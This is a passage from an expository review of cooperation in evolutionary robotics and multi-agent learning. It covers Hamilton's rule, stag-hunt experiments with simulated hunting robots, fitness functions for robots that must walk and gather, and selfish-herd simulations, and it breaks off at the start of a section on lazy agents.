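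The robot experiment could not have exposed this problem, because sharing an item always has the same cost *C* and benefit *B*, regardless of how many others share, so both methods give the same values. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, notes that biologists agree about such cases. Waibel and colleagues knew that the payoffs in their test were additive, but they argue that interactions between genes within a robot are conceptually similar to interactions between the acts of two robots. This comparison is of limited help because the critics' counterexamples depend on interactions between acts. The experiment does show that the rule can predict the evolution of neural networks in which mutations have large and complex effects.

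The dispute matters more for a task that takes two robots, such as moving a heavy token. Suppose that robots interact in pairs, that trying to cooperate costs 1 point, and that each robot gains 2 points if both try and nothing otherwise. For such cases van Veelen uses a longer rule, due to the biologist David Queller:

$$rB+\big[r+(1-r)\,p\big]D>C.$$

*D* is the extra benefit when both robots cooperate, and *p* is the share of cooperators in the population. Here *B* = 0, *D* = 2 and *C* = 1. With relatedness of 0.25, the left-hand side is 0.5 when cooperators are very rare, so cooperation declines. When half the robots cooperate, it is 1.25, so cooperation spreads. The change occurs when one third of the robots cooperate. Because relatedness and payoffs are the same throughout, comparing *r* with a fixed ratio of cost to benefit cannot predict whether cooperation will spread.

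Defenders of the original rule have several answers. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* describes how the regression version gives the right direction of change even when effects are not additive. Wild and West divide the extra benefit equally between the two partners and assume that selection is weak. Van Veelen accepts that the regression version gets the direction right, but objects that its *B* and *C* then change with the make-up of the population and no longer describe the effect of helping. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, concedes that the criticisms undermine the regression version for prediction, but values it as a way of organising research.

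Van Veelen advises finding out how fitness depends on everybody's behaviour before choosing a rule. This is more practical for robot designers than for field biologists, because designers want to make predictions and usually know the scoring formula. The short rule is enough for robots that hand over points one item at a time.

### Between clones and strangers

With clones, *r* is 1 and Hamilton's rule becomes *B* > *C*. Help then spreads whenever it adds more to the group's total than it takes away, which is what a designer normally wants. At a relatedness of 0.5, help spreads only if *B* is more than twice *C*, so some help that would raise the group's total does not spread. Among unrelated robots, help that lowers the helper's own fitness does not spread at all. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports that robots evolved with unrelated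 partners helped them even less often than chance would produce, while those evolved with clones helped a great deal.

Mixed groups can still be useful because they test more genomes than groups of clones. Testing fewer genomes put clones at a disadvantage in the 2009 experiments when robots could forage alone. In a group of eight, replacing one clone with an unrelated robot doubles the number of genomes the program can test and lowers relatedness only to 0.75. A group split six, one and one among three genomes has more than twice the relatedness of a group split three, three and two. However, two of its genomes get only one robot each, so luck has a greater influence on their scores.

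The less a helper gives up relative to what the others gain, the less related the robots need to be. When this ratio, *C*/*B*, was 0.01, the robots of Waibel and colleagues shared nearly everything even at a relatedness of 0.25. Floreano and colleagues describe a colony of 20 simulated ants in which a small food item earned its carrier 1 point and a large one earned every ant 0.8 points. If one ant is already waiting at a large item, another that helps it instead of carrying a small item gives up 0.2 points and brings the other 19 a total of 15.2. The ratio is about 0.013, so even distant relatives should help, but the researchers tested only clones and unrelated ants. The signalling robots described earlier also give some reason to think that robots need not be clones, since they performed no better at a relatedness of 1 than at 0.75.

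None of these experiments shows that a mixed group does better than clones at a task that needs specialists. All the robots in the 2011 test had the same job. In their review of embodied evolution, Bredeche and colleagues conclude that populations of similar genomes cooperate readily, but that populations with genetically distinct specialists evolve only under very specific conditions.

In embodied evolution, no program fills groups with a chosen mixture. Cazenille and colleagues point out that a swarm of clones needs a central coordinator, but robots that copy genomes from their neighbours can become related without one. A designer could try to influence relatedness through radio range or, as in the kin-tournament, the rule for choosing a genome. Cazenille and colleagues expect high relatedness to partly make up for rewards that set a robot's interests against the group's.

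But relatives that live close together also compete with one another. In a model by Wild and West, less mixing between groups made individuals more closely related but hindered cooperation, because the neighbours that helpers had helped outcompeted the helpers' relatives. The 2011 robot test avoided this by drawing parents from all 200 groups, so sharing points did not specifically reduce the chance that a robot's own clones would become parents. Robots that exchange genomes only with their neighbours lack this protection. Their designer may do better to change what each robot gains from the common task, since that change alone ended cooperation over heavy tokens among unrelated robots.

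## Robots that keep hunting small prey when joint hunting pays more

A high reward for joint work does not always lead robots to cooperate. If the reward requires a partner, a robot that attempts the work alone scores nothing, and selection removes it before others start cooperating too. A whole population can then keep a low-scoring strategy even though no robot exploits the others.

### The stag hunt

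Game theorists study this situation with the stag hunt, a game named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In the story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but when a hare runs past, one of them chases it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, reduces the story to two hunters who each choose which animal to hunt. A hare is worth 3 points, whatever the other hunter does. A share of a stag is worth 4, but a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing.

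| | Other hunter chooses the stag | Other hunter chooses a hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter chooses the stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter chooses a hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

*The first number in each cell is the payoff of the hunter in the row.*

The game has two stable outcomes, or equilibria. If both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to hares loses 1 point. If both hunt hares, a hunter who switches to the stag loses 3. In altruistic cooperation, by contrast, an individual always does better by leaving the work to others. A hare hunter is not free-riding either, because it gets its 3 points without its partner's help.

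Individual selection can still leave everyone worse off. Suppose hunters meet at random and a share *p* of them hunts stags. A stag hunter then averages 4*p* points and a hare hunter 3, so stag hunters spread only if they make up more than 75 per cent of the population. Below that threshold they die out, and every hunter ends up with 3 points instead of the 4 it would get if all hunted stags.

### Hare hunters that never learned to hunt together

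In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016) had pairs of simulated robots hunt in an arena with nine hares and nine stags, none of which moved. A robot scored 50 points for catching a hare, with or without its partner. Each robot scored 500 for a stag if both were present at the moment of capture, but a robot that caught one alone scored nothing. Each catch took 800 of the trial's 20,000 time steps.

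The researchers first evolved 30 populations of 20 robots with only hares in the arena, then added stags. In 29 populations, the robots kept hunting only hares. In the other, stags made up less than 30 per cent of the catch.

For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional model in which a single gene made an individual hunt either hares or stags. All 30 populations switched to stags. With these payoffs, only a few stag hunters are needed for stag hunting to be the better strategy. If all catches take equally long, three stag hunters in a population of 20 average about 53 points per catch, compared with 50 for the hare hunters. Mutation and chance can easily produce three stag hunters in the one-gene model.

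A robot that hunts stags must also arrive at the same stag as its partner. The robots that managed this circled around each other, which kept each in the other's view as both approached a stag. A single mutation is unlikely to both change a robot's target and give it this skill, and neither change is beneficial until several robots have both.

The missing skill mattered even when hunting a stag carried no risk. When Bernard and colleagues gave 50 points for a stag caught alone, the same as for a hare, two populations switched completely to stags and three others caught mostly stags. In the other 25, the robots hunted both hares and stags on their own.

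Pairing each robot with a clone of itself helped only a little more. Four populations switched to joint hunting, and in two others stags made up over three quarters of the catch. A mutant paired with its clone doesn't have to wait for another stag hunter to appear, but the two still can't hunt together if they can't coordinate. Fewer prey also helped, because two robots were then more likely to end up at the same animal by accident. With six prey in the arena, stags made up more than 30 per cent of the catch in nine of 30 populations, whereas cooperation did not evolve with 30 prey.

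### Thirty populations of boar hunters

Four years later, the same researchers replaced the hares with boars, which also took two robots to catch. In *Indirect genetic effects allow escape from the inefficient equilibrium* (Bernard, Bredeche and André, 2020), each robot got 125 points for a boar they caught together, 250 for a stag, and nothing for hunting either alone. Like a stag hunt, this game has a good equilibrium and a poor one, but the small prey is no longer a safe choice.

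The arena at first held one boar and one stag. For 3,000 generations the stag was worth nothing, and all 30 populations evolved to hunt the boar and avoid the stag. The researchers then raised the stag's value to 250 and let evolution run for 6,000 more generations. None of the populations began hunting the stag.

A rare mutant that hunts stags fails because it waits at the stag while its partner waits at the boar, and neither earns anything. The program tested every robot with five random partners, so the mutant failed with all five, while a boar hunter failed only if it met the mutant. With these payoffs, eight of the 20 robots would have to hunt stags before stag hunters earned more on average than boar hunters.

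Bernard and colleagues generated 100,000 mutants from a good boar hunter. Only 192 went for the stag more than 1 per cent of the time, and none always did. Choosing the stag only occasionally also lowers a robot's score if its partner always chooses the boar. A robot that does so 10 per cent of the time averages 112.5 points per attempt, down from 125.

A population can sometimes pass the threshold by chance. Chance had little influence in the main experiments, because the program kept the ten best robots in every generation and replaced only the other ten. In a separate test, the researchers used roulette-wheel selection, which leaves more to chance. Over 12,000 generations, stags came to make up more than half the catch in about half of the 12 populations. But these robots mostly hunted a mixture of prey and scored lower than the boar hunters they descended from, probably because harmful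 mutations had also survived by chance.

### Why following a partner removes the barrier

The outcome changed when the arena held nine boars and nine stags. Two boar hunters could now fail by choosing different boars, so the robots evolved to watch each other. They kept turning around one another, and when one reached an animal, the other soon joined it. The populations again began by hunting only boars, but this time 12 of the 30 switched to stags once the reward for stags reached 250.

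In another version, mutation could duplicate a robot's whole neural network. If both partners had two networks, the program made one robot use its first and the other its second, and the two networks could evolve separately. In all 30 populations, the robot using one network came to lead and the robot using the other came to follow. The leader picked an animal and got there first, while the follower kept the leader in sight and joined it. Of these populations, 22 switched to hunting stags.

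Suppose a mutation makes a leader choose stags with probability *P*, and its follower goes wherever it goes. Each robot's average per catch is then

$$125(1-P)+250P=125+125P.$$

With a partner that always hunts boars, the same mutant would average only 125(1 − *P*) points. For *P* = 0.1, the mutant averages 137.5 points with a follower and 112.5 without one. Mutants that only sometimes hunt stags used to score lower than pure boar hunters, but with followers they score higher, and a slightly higher *P* raises their score further. Evolution can therefore move from hunting boars to hunting stags in small steps.

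The robots had evolved to follow each other because it helped them catch boars, and this habit also led them to follow a partner with a mutation that made it prefer stags. Biologists call it an indirect genetic effect when a gene in one individual changes the behaviour of another that does not carry it. The leader and the follower gain equally from each stag, but the mutation still spreads because its carrier gains every time it leads, whereas an ordinary robot gains only when it happens to follow a carrier.

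Bernard and colleagues conclude that boar hunting stops being an equilibrium once one robot leads and the other follows. Their argument is convincing if the follower goes wherever the leader goes, but eight of the 30 populations had still not switched to hunting stags after 6,000 generations. Perhaps some followers hesitated to approach a stag because their ancestors had gained nothing from doing so.

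It is also doubtful that hare hunters can escape the same way. The 2016 arena held just as many animals, yet almost no population escaped, most likely because a robot that can catch hares alone gains nothing from following another, so following never evolves. The two sets of experiments also differed in their payoffs and selection methods, which makes the comparison less reliable. But *Evolution of Cooperation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) supports the same explanation. In its two-robot foraging task, robots paired with partners other than their clones evolved cooperation significantly more often if they started with coordination skills from a simpler task.

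### How to tell a stuck population from an invaded one

Low scores and uneaten stags can mean either that free-riders have taken over or that joint hunting never got started. Comparing partners' scores doesn't separate the two cases, because a hare hunter outscores a lone stag hunter by 3 points to 0 without taking anything from it. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs to know how a robot's score would change if it behaved differently while its partner did not.

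*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to measure this. The researchers trained some agents under conditions that favoured cooperation and others under conditions that discouraged it, then paired them in every combination. The average scores give four numbers: *R* when both cooperate, *P* when neither does, *S* for an agent that cooperates alone, and *T* for an agent that defects against a cooperator. If *T* is greater than *R*, an agent gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, which the researchers call greed. If *P* is greater than *S*, an agent does better to defect when its partner defects, which they call fear.

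When cooperation is the better outcome for both, fear without greed makes a stag hunt and the two together make a Prisoner's Dilemma, as *Fairness over Equality* (2026) sets out. (Greed without fear makes a game called Chicken.)

| Game | *R* | *S* | *T* | *P* | Greed (*T* − *R*) | Fear (*P* − *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, with the payoffs of Skyrms | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Boars and stags | 250 | 0 | 0 | 125 | −250 | 125 |
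| Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs of Leibo and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It is worth measuring the payoffs even when the task looks familiar. Leibo and colleagues did this for a simulated hunt in which two wolves chased one prey, and a wolf shared in the reward if it was close enough at the moment of capture. The same hunt could be a stag hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, depending on that distance and on the bonus for a joint capture. The cooperators in the test also have to be good at cooperating. If they often fail to meet, the measured *R* is too low, and their lack of skill can be mistaken for greed.

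A more direct test is to fill a population with skilled joint hunters, add a few that hunt alone, and let it evolve. In a stag hunt, the joint hunters should persist, whereas free-riders would spread, as they did among the foraging robots after the reward changed at generation 300. Starting with mostly lone hunters is less informative, because a single cooperator does badly in both cases. Bernard and colleagues made the general point in 2016 that altruism is hard to keep stable, while cooperation that benefits everyone is stable but hard to start.

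### Temporary and permanent remedies

A population stuck hunting hares therefore needs help only until enough of its members cooperate. The designer can add trained joint hunters, evolve coordination in an easier task or begin with few prey, and then withdraw the help. If the problem is free-riding, the effect of temporary help would fade, so the designer has to permanently change the credit allocation, the level of selection or the relatedness of the team. Team selection alone would do little for hare hunters, because selection has no better team to favour while every team hunts hares.

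Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied a remedy that works very differently in the two cases. They made a learning agent "prosocial" by rewarding it partly for its partner's score:

$$U_i=(1-\alpha)f_i+\alpha f_j.$$

Here $f_i$ is the agent's own score, $f_j$ is its partner's, and α is the weight on the partner's score. With α = 0.5 and Skyrms's payoffs, the agent values a joint stag hunt at 4 and two hare hunts at 3. If only one of the two hunts the stag, the agent values the outcome at 1.5, whichever one it is. The agent therefore prefers the stag when the chance that its partner will hunt it is above 37.5 per cent, half the original threshold. In the researchers' simulations of a two-player stag hunt, making one learner prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. The prosocial learner's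 own score also improves, because its partner learns that hunting stags brings a higher score.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the table, the prosocial agent always cooperates. A selfish partner learns to defect and gets 4 points, while the prosocial agent gets 0. Making one agent prosocial is therefore enough to bring about cooperation in many stag hunts, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma both agents would have to be prosocial.

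Even in stag hunts, making players prosocial helps less in larger groups. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which five players each chose how much effort to make, and the lowest effort determined everyone's benefit. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

Skyrms describes another solution, in which the payoffs stay the same but individuals learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters soon find each other and prosper, and hare hunters who copy the most successful individuals then become stag hunters. This works if individuals change partners faster than they change strategies. Otherwise, the whole group may end up hunting hares.

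The designer may also want robots to keep hunting small prey if their partners are unreliable. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the more risk-averse learning agents settled on hares and earned a team return of about 20, while the less risk-averse agents hunted stags and earned about 60. But when the researchers made a partner's behaviour less reliable, the hare hunters kept most of their return and the stag hunters' return fell sharply.

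## Robots asked to walk and to gather

The hare hunters missed the larger reward because no robot could earn it without a partner. A single fitness function can create a similar imbalance if it adds points a robot can earn alone to points that depend on its team-mates' positions. When researchers used such a function with five simulated walking robots, the robots learned to walk but hardly gathered, even though all five had the same controller and the same score.

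In gathering, which roboticists call aggregation, scattered robots come together without a central controller. Robots often have to do this before they can link up or carry something together. Gathering evolves fairly easily if the designer asks for nothing else.

### When gathering was the whole task

The SWARM-BOTS project developed small wheeled robots that could grip one another to form a larger robot, but they had to gather first. In *Evolving Aggregation Behaviors in a Swarm of Robots* (2003), Trianni, Groß and colleagues evolved this gathering behaviour in simulation, with five robots in a walled arena 2 metres square. Each robot emitted a constant tone that the others could hear from up to 50 centimetres away. It had three directional microphones to tell where sound came from and eight infrared sensors to detect nearby robots and walls.

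A trial began with the robots in random positions and lasted one minute. Over the last ten seconds, the program calculated

$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{50}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is robot *i*'s distance in centimetres from the group's centre of mass, with an upper limit of 50. A robot 10 centimetres from the centre contributes 0.8 to the average, and one 50 centimetres away or further contributes nothing. All five robots carried copies of one genome, whose fitness was the group's average over ten trials.

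The robots learned to gather in all ten evolutionary runs, but in two ways. Some formed tight clusters that stayed in place, while others formed loose clusters that moved around the arena. The tight clusters scored higher but worked well only in groups of about five. Pairs of these robots tended to bounce apart, while three or more held together. Five robots can form only one cluster of three or more, so the behaviour reliably produced a single group. With 10 or 20 robots, several stable clusters formed and never merged. Moving clusters could meet and merge, so they worked with all the group sizes tested, up to 20.

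Dorigo, Trianni and colleagues, in *Evolving Self-Organizing Behaviors for a Swarm-bot* (2004), therefore varied the group size at random between four and eight. They also added a score for motion, because robots rewarded only for closeness often evolved to turn on the spot once they had gathered. The fitness in a trial was the average, over a period at the end, of

$$D(t)\cdot S(t).$$

*D* measures closeness. A robot gets 1 if it is about as near the centre as the robots' bodies allow, and its score falls steadily to 0 over the next metre. *S* measures how straight the robots drive:

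$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{|s_{\text{left},i}-s_{\text{right},i}|}{2s_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $s_{\text{left},i}$ and $s_{\text{right},i}$ are robot *i*'s left and right wheel speeds, and $s_{\max}$ is the top speed. A robot gets 1 if both wheels turn at the same speed and 0 if they turn at full speed in opposite directions. A robot that stands still also gets 1, so this term discourages spinning more than it rewards travel.

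The robots gathered in all 20 runs. The best genomes reached about 60 per cent of the maximum fitness, roughly the product of two scores of 0.8. The Swarm-bots project's web page *Evolving clustering formation* calls the new behaviours "fully scalable", but the paper makes a weaker claim, that half of the controllers coped very well with groups of up to 40.

A robot can earn the reward *S* without help by driving straight. But the group's fitness is *S* multiplied by the score for gathering, so if the robots drive perfectly straight and never meet, their fitness is 1 × 0 = 0.

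### Adding points for walking

Pagliuca and Vitanza, in *Enhancing Aggregation in Locomotor Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), added the scores instead. They used AntBullet robots, simulated four-legged walkers with eight motorised joints that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. Five of them started in a cross formation on an unbounded plane, and the fitness function rewarded them for walking towards a target while staying near one another:

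$$F=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(P_i+D_i+S_i+J_i\right).$$

$P_i$ is the progress robot *i* makes in a time step. $S_i$ is a small deduction for strong motor commands (unrelated to the *S* of Dorigo and colleagues), and $J_i$ deducts 0.1 points for every joint bent or stretched to its limit. The distance term $D_i$ depends on how far the robot is from having each team-mate 1.5 metres away:

$$D_i=e^{-100\,\hat d_i},\qquad \hat d_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}\left|1.5-d_{ij}\right|,$$

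where $d_{ij}$ is the distance in metres between robots *i* and *j*. The target was 1.5 metres because robots that came closer might collide and stop making progress.

All five robots ran the same neural network. The researchers evolved it with OpenAI-ES, an algorithm that improves one set of connection strengths instead of breeding a population. In each generation, the algorithm draws 20 random patterns of small changes and tests each pattern twice, once added to the connection strengths and once subtracted from them. It then ranks the 40 results and shifts the connection strengths towards the changes that scored well.

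In 30 runs, the mean fitness over a trial of up to 1,000 steps was 1,769, almost all of it from walking. The robots did not gather. They usually kept their starting formation as they walked. Some crossed paths, but none stayed close enough to the target distance to score from $D_i$.

The formula made this almost inevitable. If a robot's distances are wrong by an average of 1 centimetre, $D_i$ drops from 1 to 0.37, and at 10 centimetres it drops to 0.00005. A group that moves several metres closer together therefore raises its score too little for selection to favour it.

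Five robots on flat ground also can't all earn the full point for gathering. If two of them had every team-mate exactly 1.5 metres away, the other three would each have to stand 1.5 metres from both, and only two such places exist. At most one robot can score close to 1, which limits the group's average to about 0.2 points per step. Walking earned roughly 2 points per step before deductions. Pagliuca and Vitanza suspected that the two terms had different scales, but even a perfect search would have gained little by making these robots gather. As in other cases of specification gaming, the robots scored well under the fitness function as written.

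### A gentler distance reward

A year later, Pagliuca, Trivisano and Vitanza, in *How to Evolve Aggregation in Robotic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), replaced the distance term with a much wider curve:

$$D_i=M e^{-\hat d_i^2/\sigma^2},\qquad M=7,\quad \sigma=8.$$

The first experiment left out walking. Five wheeled robots, each 17 centimetres across, started less than a metre from the middle robot in an arena 5 metres square. Their fitness was the average of $D_i$. By the end of evolution, they formed a compact group near the centre of the arena.

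The robots' final positions are better evidence of success than their score, which averaged 1.19 although the formula allows up to 7. The target distance was 1.5 millimetres. Robots of this width can't get that close if the program measures from centre to centre, so a score of 7 may have been impossible to achieve.

For the walking robots, the target remained 1.5 metres. Pagliuca and colleagues also gave each of them a camera that detected team-mates up to 8 metres away, and divided evolution into two phases of 50 million time steps each. The robots first learned only to walk and then had to gather as well:

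$$F_1=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(P_i+S_i+J_i),$$

$$F_2=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(0.1P_i+D_i+S_i+J_i).$$

The second formula kept a tenth of the walking reward so that the robots would not lose the skill they had just learned.

Over ten runs, the average fitness was 1,655 before the switch and 4,445 at the end. This increase is weak evidence of gathering, because the new formula also rewards robots for distances they already kept. If the robots walked about as well as before, $0.1P_i$ contributed only about 200 points and $D_i$ contributed well over 4,000, yet most groups still ended up in something like their starting cross.

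To measure how spread out the robots were, the researchers used

$$\text{dispersion}=\frac{1}{4R^2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lVert p_i-\bar p\rVert^2,$$

where $p_i$ is a robot's position, $\bar p$ is the group's centre and *R* is the radius of a robot. On average, dispersion rose during the trial and ended at 222.9, so the robots drifted apart. In two of the best runs it fell, ending at 85.6 and 97.0. Since the formula squares distances, a dispersion of 85.6 means that the robots were still about 62 per cent as far from their centre as at the average dispersion of 222.9.

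Pagliuca and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement on the 2024 study, in which the robots did not gather at all. The robots also walked better. In 2024 they had typically kept one leg stretched out for balance, but now some used all four legs and others moved in a kind of gallop.

### Why the robots kept walking apart

A robot can earn $P_i$ alone, but $D_i$ also depends on the other four robots. If a new gait carries a robot 10 per cent further, its progress score rises by 10 per cent wherever its team-mates are. Turning towards a team-mate closes the gap only if the team-mate doesn't walk away just as fast, and it reduces the robot's progress towards the target. Pagliuca and his co-authors give this as a reason for the robots' behaviour in both studies.

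Under the 2025 formula, five robots could score nearly the maximum for both walking and gathering by walking close together. But this takes coordination, and moving the last part of the way towards each other adds little to their score. The following values come from putting distances into the two published formulas, not from either study's results.

| Average deviation from the target distance | $D_i$ in 2024 (maximum 1) | $D_i$ in 2025 (maximum 7) |
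|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 7.00 |
| 1 cm | 0.37 | 7.00 |
| 10 cm | 0.00005 | 7.00 |
| 1 m | practically 0 | 6.89 |
| 2 m | practically 0 | 6.58 |
| 5 m | practically 0 | 4.74 |
| 8 m | practically 0 | 2.58 |

With *M* = 7 and σ = 8, a robot whose distances are off by an average of 2 metres still gets

$$7e^{-2^2/8^2}\approx6.58,$$

or 94 per cent of the maximum. Robots that walk 3.5 metres apart therefore have almost nothing to gain by closing up to 1.5. An observer would hardly call them gathered, but by this proxy they nearly are.

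The flat top of the curve can't be the whole explanation, because most groups never got close enough to reach it. An average $D_i$ of a little over 4 points per step corresponds to a deviation of 5 to 6 metres, where the curve is steep. Reducing the deviation from 5.5 to 4.5 metres would earn a robot another 0.74 points per step, while all its walking in the second phase was worth only about 0.2. So by then a robot had more to gain from gathering than from walking, at least until the robots were within a few metres of one another.

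The two failures therefore seem to have different causes. In 2024, the formula gave almost no reward for gathering. In 2025, much higher scores were possible, but evolution did not produce the behaviour needed to reach them.

One reason may be a lack of time. The wheeled robots had 1.5 billion steps in which to evolve, and their score levelled off after about 500 million. The walking robots had a harder task and only 50 million steps with the distance term. The order of the two phases may also have mattered. The camera did not affect the score in the first phase, so the robots learned to walk without responding to one another. To gather in the second phase, they had to steer by the camera while keeping their balance and gait. Longer runs, or a first phase in which the camera affected the score, would help to test these explanations.

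Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, discuss how a fitness function can lead evolution to a dead end by failing to reward the intermediate steps towards a good solution. Researchers call this "deception", although no robot deceives another. Gomes and his co-authors tried an alternative called novelty search on swarms with identical controllers. It ignores the goal and scores a controller by how much its behaviour differs from what the program has already seen:

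$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the *k* most similar behaviours on record. A swarm that gathers in a new way scores well even if it gathers badly, and later controllers can build on it. In their experiments, which included a gathering task, novelty search found solutions about as good as those of ordinary evolution even where the fitness function was not misleading.

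Novelty search might have helped the walking robots of 2025, because a better-scoring behaviour existed. It could not have fixed the 2024 fitness function. Novelty search alone does not favour robots that walk together, so the designer would still have to choose among the behaviours it found, and choosing by the 2024 score would again have selected the fast walkers.

Another option is to make the individual reward depend on the collective one, as Dorigo and colleagues did by multiplying. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, used a version of this for simulated robots that had to fill a shape on the ground. A robot earned 1 point if it was inside the shape, was not colliding with anything and was well placed relative to its neighbours and the empty space around it, and nothing otherwise. The robots learned to fill a star and a letter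 B.

These successes don't prove that multiplication would work for the walking robots. The SWARM-BOTS robots had wheels and could hardly avoid meeting in their walled arena. A product is also hard to improve at first, because a group that can neither walk nor gather still scores close to zero after any small change. Pagliuca and colleagues could avoid that problem by keeping their first phase and multiplying progress by closeness only in the second. The problem would not arise in a physically joined robot, since its parts can't walk away from one another.

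### Neglect without competition

Pagliuca and Vitanza wrote in 2024 that their robots were "acting egoistically". This fits their visible behaviour, since each robot walks towards the target as if the others were not there, but no robot gained an advantage over its team-mates by doing so. All five had the same controller, the program averaged their scores, and OpenAI-ES adjusted the one set of connection strengths they shared. Because the robots also shared one genome, a robot that walked further than the rest could not leave more copies of its genome than they did.

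The robots did not free-ride either, because none of them produced the benefit of a gathered group for others to share. Their failure is closer to that of the boar hunters, who all stayed with a poorer way of scoring. But a boar hunter that changed its target had to wait for a partner with the same mutation, whereas any change in the walking robots' controller reached all five at once. The walking robots therefore had willing partners, but they lacked a controller that could coordinate them.

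Pagliuca and Vitanza also suggest that the robots' identical controllers help explain their individualism, but the other evidence is against this. The SWARM-BOTS robots had identical controllers too, and they gathered in all 30 runs of the two studies. Clones also cooperated better than unrelated robots in the foraging experiments. Different controllers might still help if the group needed a leader to follow, as the hunting robots did, but neither study of walking robots tested this.

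The same reward terms could produce real free-riding if the robots had separate genomes and the program selected them individually. The distance between two robots is the same for both, whichever of them closes it, so a robot could walk straight ahead, collect all its progress points and leave the steering to its team-mates. They would lose progress by turning towards it, while its own $D_i$ would rise without it losing any. Averaging the scores removes this incentive but does not make coordination easier to learn.

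### Selfish agents that gather

Conversely, agents may form a tight group even when the designer scores each one only on its own survival. William Hamilton explained in 1971 how this could happen in animals. Minasandra (2020), in *'Geometry for the Selfish Herd' by William D Hamilton*, recounts Hamilton's opening example, in which frogs sit around the edge of a circular lily pond where a snake lives.

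Suppose the snake surfaces at a random point on the edge and takes the nearest frog. Each frog is taken if the snake surfaces in the stretch of edge closest to that frog, which extends halfway to its neighbour on either side. Hamilton called this stretch the frog's domain of danger. A frog with neighbours 40 and 20 centimetres away has a domain of 30 centimetres. If it jumps into a gap of 10 centimetres between two other frogs, its domain shrinks to 5 centimetres.

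The jumping frog has reduced its own domain by 25 centimetres and those of its two new neighbours by 5 in total. The domains of the two frogs it left behind have grown by 30 centimetres in total, so they now have a reason to jump as well. The frogs end up in heaps because each is trying to put others between itself and the snake. The group as a whole is no safer than before, because the snake still catches a frog every time.

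Olson, Knoester and Adami (2013), in *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*, tested the idea with 250 simulated prey. Each had its own genome, which encoded a small network of probabilistic logic gates, and its fitness was the number of time steps it survived:

$$W_i=T_i.$$

The program selected prey individually from a mixed group. In the foraging experiments, this combination had led robots to abandon the heavy tokens.

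The prey could move safely for the first 250 of 1,000 steps. After that, an attack removed one of them every four steps. The researchers measured crowding by the average number of prey within 30 virtual metres of one another. They regarded 15 or more as a cohesive swarm and 5 or fewer as no grouping.

Without attacks, prey evolved to spread out. When attacks struck the prey nearest to a random point, as in the story of the pond, cohesive swarms took more than 5,000 generations to evolve. When attacks always came from outside the group, or when each attack struck close to the previous one, swarms evolved in fewer than 1,000. Olson and colleagues conclude that the way predators attack matters more than Hamilton assumed. Frequent attacks on the densest part of the swarm, as when a whale feeds on krill, prevented swarming.

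In the experiments where every attack killed exactly one animal, about 187 of the 250 prey died in each trial however they behaved, and the average survival time was always about 720 steps. Selecting whole herds by average survival would therefore not have favoured any behaviour, because every herd would have scored about the same. Individual selection still produced swarms, because prey inside the group lived longer than prey at the edge.

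Olson and colleagues then let predators evolve along with the prey. In one version, a predator's chance of catching its target fell with crowding:

$$P_{\text{capture}}=\frac{1}{A},$$

where *A* is the number of prey within 30 metres of the target, including the target itself. With four others nearby, the chance is 20 per cent. After 1,200 generations, the average number of nearby prey was 26.2. Without this rule it was only 3.9, and the prey scattered.

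The researchers take this as support for Hamilton, but crowding now protected the whole group as well as the individual, because more attacks failed. They describe the capture rule as a possible stand-in for group defence. The earlier experiments are a purer test of the selfish herd because the number of deaths was fixed. Even with the capture rule, swarms formed only when predators were faster than prey.

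Mi and colleagues found something similar with reinforcement learning. Their simulated prey lost a point when a predator touched them, lost a little for the effort of moving, and earned nothing for being near one another. They still learned to move in the same direction, with or without predators, but drew together only when predators were present.

To find out where the prey were going, the researchers placed a virtual prey, invisible to the others, at many points in the arena and recorded how the trained controller would steer it. The prey converged on the lines equally far from the two nearest predators. This suggests that the prey gathered partly because they were all heading for the same safe places, which is a different way of forming a herd from hiding behind a neighbour.

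Food can bring agents together as well. Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, trained simulated foragers that each earned 1 point for every target they found. The foragers could not see the targets, but they could see other foragers within a certain range and whether any of them had just found a target.

When the foragers could see only a short distance, they searched as if they were blind. Beyond a certain range, they instead kept turning until a successful forager came into view and then headed straight for it. Their rate of finding targets jumped, and they began to cluster. With one combination of settings, the change happened when they could see six steps ahead.

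Foragers could join the others without giving up points, because a neighbour's success showed them where to find their own food. This worked best when a target that one forager had emptied remained available to the rest. When an emptied target was temporarily empty for everyone, the foragers gathered only if they could see considerably further, because a target beside a nearby successful forager would still be empty when they arrived.

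## Team members that do nothing under a shared reward

Agents that share every reward equally may leave nearly all the work to one of them. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn from rewards in the same environment, call this the lazy-agent problem. By contrast, simulated prey gathered even though the program scored each one only on its own survival.

### One agent scores and the other keeps away

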